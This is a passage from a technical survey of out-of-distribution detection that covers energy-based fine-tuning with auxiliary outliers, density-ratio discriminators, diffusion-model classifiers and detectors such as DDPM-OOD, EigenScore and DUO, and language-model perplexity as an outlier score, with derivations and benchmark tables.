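The first term pushes the energy of training images below m_in, and the second pushes the energy of outliers above m_out. For CIFAR-10, the best thresholds were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, and the sum of the two terms had a weight of 0.1 relative to the classification loss.

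Before fine-tuning, the classifier in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gave one CIFAR-10 image an energy of −11.19 and one house-number image an energy of −7.11, with a confidence of at least 0.99 on both. The fine-tuning loss penalizes training images with energies above −23 and auxiliary outliers with energies below −5. If the house-number image were used as an auxiliary outlier, the squared penalties would be 11.81² = 139.5 for the training image and 2.11² = 4.5 for the outlier, and multiplying their sum by the loss weight of 0.1 would give 14.4. Nearly all of this loss comes from the training image, so fine-tuning would at first mostly lower that image's energy.

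Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin between the energies of in-distribution data and auxiliary outliers. The gap was stable, but the energies themselves drifted, because adding a constant to every energy leaves such a loss unchanged.

The next table gives averages over six sets of outliers. "Accepted" is the share of outliers that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

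| Score | CIFAR-10, accepted | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accepted | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Confidence after outlier exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 | 58.1% | 0.852 |
| Energy after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 47.6% | 0.885 |

Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics card and changed the classification error by less than one percentage point. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.67 for JEM's density. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, so the smaller differences between the two methods that use outliers could be due to chance.

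### Outlier losses for flows

Schirrmeister and colleagues found the pairwise margin loss unstable when they trained Glow with it. Their alternative builds on their likelihood ratio, which divides the main model's density p by the density p_g of a Glow trained on Tiny Images. For each auxiliary image x they add

−λ log σ([log p_g(x) − log p(x)] / T)

where σ is the logistic function, λ is a weight and T is a temperature. The loss is small when the main model gives the auxiliary image much less density than the reference does. The margin loss compares two different images, whose costs can differ by thousands of bits because of texture alone. The new loss compares two models on the same image, which may be why it trains more smoothly.

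The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers.

| Outliers | Score | No outlier loss | Margin loss | Ratio-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Likelihood | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| SVHN | Likelihood ratio | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.845 |
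| LSUN | Likelihood | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| LSUN | Likelihood ratio | 0.892 | 0.757 | 0.941 |

With the ratio-based loss, plain likelihood does about as well as the ratio on CIFAR-100 and LSUN. The CIFAR-100 result is high for a density over pixels, but CIFAR-100's photographs come from the same collection as the auxiliary outliers.

To test whether a flow can separate two image sets, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one set and lower that of the other. They stopped lowering it for any image whose log-likelihood had fallen below −100,000 (−30,000 for grey images). The flow clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, regardless of which set's likelihood they raised. Flows therefore have enough capacity to tell these images apart, but ordinary training does not optimize for this.

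But the separation did not extend to a dataset left out of training. A flow trained to assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When SVHN replaced CelebA in training, CelebA got about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### From a density to a density ratio

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what score such training produces with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. They start from a plain discriminator, a network trained to output the probability D(x) that x came from the training set rather than the auxiliary set. Let p_in and p_out be the two densities, and let λ now be the number of auxiliary outliers per training input. At a given x, the expected loss is proportional to

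−p_in(x) log D(x) − λ p_out(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)] = r(x) / [r(x) + λ]

where r(x) = p_in(x)/p_out(x). D rises whenever r rises, so the two rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC for any outliers.

The energy loss leads to the same ranking. Between the two thresholds, and with equal numbers of both kinds of input, the expected loss at x is proportional to

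D(x) (E − m_in)² + (1 − D(x)) (m_out − E)²

which is lowest at E = D(x) m_in + (1 − D(x)) m_out. With thresholds of −23 and −5, an input that is 90% likely to be a training image gets an energy of −21.2, and one that is 10% likely gets −6.8. The classification loss does not interfere, since a constant added to every logit leaves it unchanged. The optimal energy depends on the training density only through the ratio, so it is no longer the energy of a density model of the training data.

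As a one-dimensional example, suppose the training data follow a standard normal distribution. The table compares the ratio for two sets of auxiliary outliers, one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and a broader one with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

| x | Training density | Ratio, outliers near 4 | Ratio, broad outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0 | 0.40 | 2,981 | 5 |
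| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

With outliers only near 4, the ideal score rates −10 as far more ordinary than 0, the centre of the training data. A real network's score at −10 could be anything, since neither the training data nor the outliers include examples there. With the broad outliers, the score ranks all three points sensibly.

With uniform auxiliary outliers, the ratio ranks inputs as the density does, so in the ideal case, fitting a density is equivalent to training a discriminator against uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10. Their discriminator and a PixelCNN++ both separated the photographs from noise perfectly, but their scores differed on other image datasets. The discriminator scored 0.712 on SVHN and 0.351 on CelebA, while PixelCNN++ scored 0.071 and 0.578. Random noise almost never looks like a photograph, so training against it hardly constrains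 the score on other photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation, but density models assign SVHN higher likelihood than their training data too regularly for chance to explain the SVHN result.

The derivation does not cover the pairwise margin loss, under which PixelCNN++ remains a normalised density. If the true density is practically zero at every auxiliary image, a model that matches it exactly already has no margin loss, and the added term can only correct estimation errors. The margin loss pulls the model away from the true density if that density is high at some of the auxiliary images.

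### Comparison with a plain discriminator

If the ideal scores are the same, a discriminator should detect outliers about as well as the more elaborate methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all of them on CIFAR-10, using the same network and auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a set of about nine million photographs. The second column averages results over seven sets of outliers, at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

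| Method | Outliers accepted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier's confidence | 53.0% | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Energy margins | 18.6% | 0.969 | 0.769 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2% | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| Separate discriminator | 23.5% | 0.964 | 0.586 |
| Discriminator sharing layers with the classifier | 19.6% | 0.988 | 0.683 |
| Shared discriminator × classifier's confidence | 16.0% | 0.987 | 0.897 |

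The discriminator does nearly as well as energy margins on average, and sharing layers with the classifier improves it. But on CIFAR-100, the scores that estimate only the density ratio do worse than a classifier trained without outliers. Multiplying the discriminator's output by the classifier's confidence fixes this. The product is a hybrid in which a discriminator replaces the density model.

Outlier exposure combines the same two quantities inside one classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its ideal prediction for class y, with K classes, is

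D(x) p(y|x) + (1 − D(x)) / K

where p(y|x) is the ideal ordinary classifier. Meinke and Hein's hybrid computes the same mixture explicitly, with Gaussian mixtures supplying D.

This mixture can fail to separate ambiguous inliers from outliers. Suppose a classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin, half the training photographs show the side common to all countries, and the auxiliary outliers are poker chips. The right prediction for the common side is 1/K for each of the K countries. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for poker chips, so confidence cannot separate the two. The product in the last row of the table can separate them because the discriminator recognises a coin from either side.

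A discriminator can also learn from training images without class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, outlier exposure could train only on those and accepted 86% of outliers, while the shared discriminator trained on all the images and accepted 28%.

### Dependence on the auxiliary set

All these methods may detect only outliers that resemble the auxiliary ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with other auxiliary sets, and the table gives the AUROCs. The training details differ slightly between rows, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

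| Auxiliary outliers | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | Shared discriminator, CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure, CelebA | Shared discriminator, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| OpenImages | 0.900 | 0.683 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.883 | 0.552 | 0.836 | 0.651 |

With SVHN as the auxiliary set, the discriminator and outlier exposure both detected house numbers perfectly, but the discriminator scored only 0.373 on LSUN classrooms. It had learned to recognise house numbers, which is little help in deciding whether a photograph belongs to CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure degrades less because its score still includes the classifier's confidence.

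The best results use auxiliary outliers from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Its creators have withdrawn Tiny Images because it contained offensive images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found no replacement that works as well for CIFAR-10.

A large auxiliary set can also fail if a trivial detail distinguishes it from the training data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank the auxiliary images with a different interpolation method from the one used for the training images, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy in training but learned nothing useful about other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues met the same problem with text, so for their character-level model they lowercased the Wikipedia articles and removed characters that never occur in Penn Treebank.

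The variety of auxiliary outliers seems to matter more than their number. In experiments with classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 Tiny Images worked almost as well as the much larger sample they normally used. When they drew the auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 30 improved detection, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, from 78.5% to 85.1%. Increasing it from 30 to 50 added only 0.2 points.

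The auxiliary outliers need not closely resemble the outliers seen at test time. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to Tiny Images became better at detecting emojis. Concentrating on outliers that look like the training data is not always best. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest cases but became slightly worse on noise.

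Synthetic outliers do not have to be collected, but early attempts to use them were disappointing. Adding noise to training images did not help, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a method that trains a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images near the boundaries between classes. For CIFAR-10, the GAN's images raised the average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and fine-tuning the same classifier on real Tiny Images raised it to 0.972. For CIFAR-100, the three figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. These GANs date from 2018, so the comparison does not show how outliers from current image generators would perform.

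Yin and colleagues' dual adversarial training (2025) uses altered photographs, which fall between real and synthetic outliers. The resulting energy score did worse on SVHN than the one Liu and colleagues obtained with unaltered images (0.801 against 0.99), but Yin and colleagues' model also has to generate images and resist adversarial attacks.

Even a broad set of natural photographs leaves most of the input space uncovered. Meinke and Hein showed this for outlier exposure by searching near random noise.

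## Diffusion models as classifiers and as outlier detectors

A diffusion model can supply both parts of a hybrid without auxiliary outliers. Its network learns only to remove noise from images. The network's errors depend on the label given with an image and on the image itself, so they can help both to choose a class and to detect outliers.

### Denoising error and likelihood

Training begins by mixing an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

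x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step t usually runs from 1 to 1,000. Over these steps ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so x_1 is almost the original image and x_1000 is almost pure noise. A network ε_θ(x_t, t) predicts the noise, and training reduces its squared error. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step.

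A diffusion model resembles a VAE whose encoder only adds noise, and it likewise gives a lower bound on log p(x). Apart from a constant and a small term for the last step, the bound is

−Σ_t w_t · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The exact weights w_t are largest at low noise levels, where the error depends mainly on fine detail. Many models train with equal weights instead, which improves the generated images. Their denoising error is therefore a reweighted version of the bound, with less emphasis on detail.

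### Choosing a class by removing noise

Text-to-image models predict the noise from a written prompt as well as the noisy image. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used this to classify images without training on labelled examples:

1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a Samoyed dog".
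2. Pick a random step t and add noise to the image.
3. Predict the noise under each prompt and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat with new noise, average the errors for each prompt, and choose the class with the lowest average.

If the classes are equally common, p(y|x) is proportional to the likelihood of the image under each prompt, by Bayes' theorem. The negative average error serves as a proxy for the log-likelihood.

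The classifier has to test every prompt with the same noise. Suppose two prompts give errors of 512 and 515 with one noise sample, and 498 and 501 with another. The errors change by 14 between samples, but the first prompt's error is 3 lower both times. In Clark and Jaini's tests, sharing the noise cut the number of samples by a factor of about 100, and dropping implausible classes early cut it by a further factor of 8 to 10.

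The method is still slow. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds on one graphics card to identify the breed of a pet in a photograph, and about 1,000 seconds to sort an image into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Clark and Jaini say their method "does not produce a practical classifier" and present it mainly as a way to study what diffusion models have learned.

The table gives accuracies for Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and for two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The three models had different training data, so the comparison is rough.

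| Dataset | Stable Diffusion | CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Pet breeds | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Aircraft types | 26.4% | 19.3% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

Clark and Jaini also tested Google's Imagen, which reached 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On photographs altered so that an object has the texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin, Imagen identified the shape 84.4% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a large CLIP model.

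A fairer test compares models trained on the same images. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues built a classifier from a Diffusion Transformer trained only on ImageNet, with class labels instead of prompts. It reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-101 and 81.2% for the best of three vision transformers. Training on p(x|y) therefore does not by itself make a model a poor classifier, even though Fetaya and colleagues' likelihood-trained Glow had done far worse on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The weighting does affect the result, however, as the Diffusion Transformer's accuracy fell to 74.0% when the exact bound was used instead of equal weights.

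### Shortcuts and shifted data

The Diffusion Transformer did unusually well on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. It scored 30.2%, against 20.8% for the best vision transformer. Part of this lead is due to how the images were selected, since any classifier that errs differently from a ResNet-50 has an advantage on them. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the Diffusion Transformer scored 33.9%, below the same vision transformer's 39.9%.

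Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, studied a more specific weakness, reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not always elsewhere. For instance, few men in CelebA are blond, so a classifier of hair colour can score well by recognising men. Li et al. trained all models from scratch, and their generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a language model for text. The table gives accuracy on the group where it is lowest, or on data from a new source. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

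| Benchmark | Images or text | Ordinary classifier | Best corrected classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or acceptable comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

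Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier stops learning from an example once a shortcut gives the right answer with high confidence, because the loss is then close to zero. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so its loss never gets that low. This matches measurements on CivilComments, where the ordinary classifier's gradients soon vanished on most examples, while the generative classifier's did not.

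In an experiment directly relevant to hybrid models, they trained a language model on both p(x) and p(y|x), much as the DIGLM does with images. Its accuracy on the worst-served group was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for training on p(y|x) alone and 61.4% for training on p(x|y). Adding p(x) to the objective therefore did not make the model more robust, and the improvement required conditioning the density on the label.

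The advantage has limits, since on ordinary CivilComments data the generative classifier scored 79.8% and the discriminative one 90.6%. Li, Kumar and Pathak reproduced this kind of trade-off with Gaussian data in which one feature truly reflects the class and another, the shortcut, agrees with it 90% of the time. A linear generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the true feature four times as variable, logistic regression did better on both ordinary and shifted data.

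Results on other kinds of shift are mixed. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), the diffusion classifier beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers on sketches of ImageNet objects, but a classifier built on VAR, an autoregressive image model, had no noticeable advantage outside ImageNet-A. *CNS-Bench* (2025) added snow or a cartoon style to images at gradually increasing strength. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for a vision transformer trained with labels and 5 for one pre-trained without labels. The clearest gains so far are on data with a misleading shortcut.

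### When no class fits

This kind of robustness concerns images that belong to one of the classes. If an image belongs to none of them, every prompt is wrong, but a diffusion classifier still picks the one that fits best. The errors below are invented.

| Prompt | Photograph of a dog | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 105 | 61 |
| Dog | 100 | 62 |
| Truck | 108 | 60 |

The classifier labels the first image a dog with 99% probability and the second a truck with 67%. Only the differences within a column affect these probabilities, so anything that makes an image easy to denoise under every prompt cancels out. An outlier score has to use the overall level of the errors, which is lower for the house number because that image is smooth.

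Converting the errors into a likelihood doesn't solve the problem. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared outlier scores on all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. A diffusion model's likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.584, and correcting it for image complexity lowered this to 0.576. Typicality, WAIC and DoSE, all computed with Glow, scored about 0.70.

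The 0.584 figure probably depends on the method used to estimate the likelihood. Javid and colleagues report 0.545 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, and 0.635 with the two swapped. Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model almost always ranked outliers as more likely than normal images in the first case, but ranked them correctly almost every time in the second.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) corrects the likelihood bound for image complexity by dividing the part from low noise levels by the total, so no separate reference model is needed. Most other work has abandoned likelihood and uses the denoising process differently.

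### Reconstruction and inpainting

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, measure how well a model restores an image after damage. Their method, DDPM-OOD, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels, from slight to complete.
2. From each noisy copy, run the model's denoising steps back to a clean image.
3. Compare each result with the original in two ways, by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, a distance between the features that a separate image network computes.
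4. Express each of the 200 measurements in standard deviations from its average on held-out in-distribution images, and take the mean.

The noise acts as an adjustable bottleneck. With very little noise, the model can copy almost any image, and with complete noise it produces a new image unrelated to the input. At intermediate levels, it fills in what the noise has hidden with patterns from its training data, which should fit an ordinary image but distort an outlier.

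For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.979, while squared error at a single noise level reached 0.378. DDPM-OOD uses both LPIPS and a range of noise levels, so LPIPS may contribute as much to the improvement as the range does.

Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023), hides part of the image with a mask instead of adding noise to all of it. The diffusion model fills in the hidden part, and the distance between the result and the original is the outlier score. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives good evidence for the idea behind LMD. It describes diffusion models trained on celebrity faces that often filled large gaps in pictures of animals with structure typical of their training data. But when Javid and colleagues trained on faces and used animal portraits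 as outliers, LMD scored only 0.485. The filled-in part can look obviously wrong to a viewer without producing a larger measured distance.

### Paths and posterior covariance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) introduces DiffPath. The method runs the diffusion process from an image towards Gaussian noise, without reconstructing the image, and records how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. One version uses only the bending, and another uses six numbers that cover both quantities. An image counts as an outlier if its statistics are unusual compared with those of in-distribution images.

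Only this last comparison involves the in-distribution data, so one diffusion model can serve for every dataset. Javid and colleagues used a model trained on CelebA in their tests. DiffPath separated CelebA from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.328 with SVHN as the in-distribution data and CelebA as the outliers.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure how uncertain the model is about the clean image. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the ideal denoiser D(x_t) returns their average. Their spread around that average is the posterior covariance. For noise of standard deviation σ added to the image, it obeys an exact identity:

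Cov[x | x_t] = σ² · ∂D(x_t)/∂x_t

So the uncertainty is large in directions where a small change to the noisy image causes a large change in the denoised one. EigenScore finds those directions by trial:

1. Add noise to the image and pick a few random directions.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, and see how the denoised image changes.
3. Use those changes as the next directions, keep them perpendicular to one another, and repeat until they settle.
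4. Add up the largest variances found, standardise the sum at each noise level using training images, and total the results.

A high total suggests an outlier. The repeated trials take about 7,000 runs of the network per image.

### Why reconstruction error can invert

Shoushtari and colleagues argue that denoising error, unlike likelihood, is always higher on average for outliers. Their proof shows only that, on outliers, the ideal denoiser for the training data does worse than a denoiser made for those outliers. For denoising error to be a reliable score, it would have to be higher on outliers than on training data, which the proof doesn't show.

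Javid and colleagues, who include Shoushtari, work out the comparison that matters. Let D_P and D_Q be the ideal denoisers for the training distribution P and the outlier distribution Q, and let V be the lowest average error that any denoiser can achieve on a distribution. At each noise level, the error of D_P satisfies

E_Q[error] − E_P[error] = [V(Q) − V(P)] + E_Q‖D_Q(x_t) − D_P(x_t)‖²

The last term is the mismatch between the two denoisers and can't be negative. The term in brackets compares how hard the two distributions are to denoise, and it is negative when the outliers are easier to denoise. The identity has the same form as the entropy identity for likelihood, and simple outliers can cause an inversion in the same way.

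In the earlier example, the training data have variance 1 and the outliers have the same mean but variance 0.01. With equal parts of signal and noise, the lowest possible errors are 0.50 for the training data and 0.01 for the outliers, a difference of −0.49. The mismatch from using the training-data denoiser on the outliers adds back only 0.24, so its error is 0.25 on the outliers and 0.50 on its own data. Posterior covariance does not help either, because for a single Gaussian it is the same at every input.

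Javid and colleagues measured the two terms on images by training a second denoiser on SVHN house numbers. When the first denoiser was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the amount by which SVHN was easier to denoise. Their pixel error, taken from a single denoising step at low to moderate noise, had an AUROC against SVHN of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100.

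DDPM-OOD avoids the inversion on these pairs, but not on all pairs. When trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.208 on SVHN.

### The two-sheet example

Reconstruction can fail even when the outliers vary as much as the training data within each cluster. Javid and colleagues imagine training data on two parallel sheets and outliers on the plane midway between them. When there is too much noise to tell which sheet a point came from, the best guess is an average of the two, which lies near the midplane. The denoiser then moves training points off their sheets and leaves outliers almost in place.

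Only the direction between the sheets matters, so one number per point is enough. Put the sheets at −1 and 1 and the outliers at 0. The ideal denoiser for noise of standard deviation σ is then tanh(x_t/σ²), which gives these averages:

| Noise, σ | Error, training data | Error, outliers | Posterior variance, training data | Posterior variance, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
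| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Reconstruction error ranks the outliers correctly only at the lowest noise level. The posterior variance ranks them correctly at all three levels, because a noisy outlier is more likely than a noisy training point to fall where both sheets are plausible. Javid and colleagues prove that this ranking holds at every noise level, although at σ = 3 the difference is too small to be of much use. The proof applies to outliers midway between clusters, where this score works best.

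### Combining error and sensitivity

DUO standardises two scores on held-out in-distribution images and takes their weighted average. The first is the single-step pixel error. The second resembles EigenScore but uses an intermediate layer of the network. It measures how strongly that layer's features respond when the noisy image is shifted along 32 random directions.

The method must select a layer and a weight without access to outliers, so it uses rotated and flipped copies of in-distribution images as stand-ins. These copies are still a guess about what outliers will look like. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using real outliers from another dataset, the mean AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

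The next table compares the methods on the same 12 pairs. The times are for one image on an A100 graphics card.

| Score | Mean AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | – |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.29 |
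| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average and is about as fast as DiffPath. Feature sensitivity accounts for most of its performance, averaging 0.856 on its own against 0.704 for the pixel error. Adding the pixel error can worsen detection where that error is inverted. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, sensitivity alone scored 0.899 and the combination 0.839.

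Photographs with similar textures are still difficult. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, DUO had an AUROC of 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on CelebA. Each test used 500 images of each kind, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017, and DUO's lead over EigenScore on CIFAR-10 could be chance. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, DUO's 0.876 is about what Meinke and Hein obtained from an ordinary classifier's confidence. DUO needs no class labels, but someone who already has a classifier might gain little from it on such outliers.

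Results on larger images are better. DUO separated 256 × 256 photographs of faces from animal portraits and microscope images with an AUROC of 0.999. With 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs as the training data, it scored 0.952 on SVHN and 0.813 on textures.

Javid and colleagues also applied DUO to recorded movements of simulated robots. It detected random movements almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.997 or above. But when the training data covered a controller's whole learning history, DUO barely detected recordings from the moderately skilled controller that this learning produced, with scores between 0.513 and 0.579.

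## Language model perplexity as an outlier score

Most language models are autoregressive, so they give every text an exact probability, and one can apply Bishop's rule without a bound or an invertible network. The usual outlier score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). A high perplexity suggests that the text is an outlier.

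### Length and rare tokens

For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

Suppose a model gives the four words of "The train was late" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001 and its fourth root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. A model that chose each word from ten equally likely ones would get the same score. The table shows what happens when the text contains a rare word or more tokens.

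| Text | Total probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "The train was late" | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| "The train was purple", with probability 0.00002 for "purple" | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| Forty tokens, on average as predictable as the first sentence | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10 |
| The same forty tokens, with one made 10,000 times less likely | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 12.6 |

Ranking texts by total probability mostly ranks them by length. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on paragraph-long film reviews (IMDB) and used one- or two-sentence reviews (SST-2) as outliers. The AUROC was close to 0 with total log-probability as the score and 0.969 with perplexity.

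Perplexity still depends on length because a single rare token raises it more in a short text than in a long one. Such a token multiplies the perplexity of the four-word sentence by 10 but that of the forty-token text by only 1.26. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for the misspelt "This film is goodd", so one extra letter raises perplexity much more than reversing the meaning does.

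Short texts also give the model little context for predicting their first words. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports raised perplexity in single words and short phrases taken from ordinary conversations. The perplexity calculation returned no valid number for some one-word messages, such as "yes".

### Predictable outliers and surprising ordinary text

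Averaging over tokens does not remove the entropy effect that inverts image likelihoods. For texts of equal length, the average log-perplexity is the entropy per token plus the model's misfit per token. Suppose a model is trained on film reviews, which have an entropy of 4.5 bits per token, and its misfit on them is 0.2 bits. Railway announcements are absent from its training data and its misfit on them is 1.5 bits, but their entropy is only 1.5 bits. The typical perplexity is then 2^4.7, or about 26, for the reviews and 2^3, or 8, for the announcements, so the announcements look less like outliers than the reviews do. Low entropy reduces the perplexity of any formulaic kind of text in the same way.

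The misfit can also be small, because most language models start from general pretraining. A model fine-tuned on film reviews can still predict grammar and common words in any fluent English text, and a text on another subject may differ only in a few nouns. Conversely, an ordinary invoice contains reference numbers that no model could predict, no matter how many invoices it has trained on.

Language models give repetitive text low perplexity, much as flows give constant images the highest likelihood. Suppose the sentence "The train was late" has a perplexity of 10. If it appears ten times in a row and the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.4. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, all prompts ending with 20 spaced exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18.

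Arora and colleagues measured the effect on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 when the outliers were pairs with "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence. The AUROC was 0.045 when the second sentence largely repeated the first but contained a word of opposite meaning. In both cases the model could predict much of the text from the text just before it.

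### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues also compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. They sorted the pairs by what changes between the training data and the outliers. In a semantic shift, the change is in the features that determine the class, as when a news classifier receives an article on a topic it has no class for. In a background shift, the task stays the same but the style or domain changes, for instance from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

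They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on each training set to measure perplexity, and a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size to measure confidence. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the pairs. SNLI and RTE pose the same task as MNLI.

| Trained on | Outliers | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five most common topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
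| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts but worse on both semantic shifts. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in a review reflect its style and subject matter rather than its verdict, so a classifier has little reason to use them.

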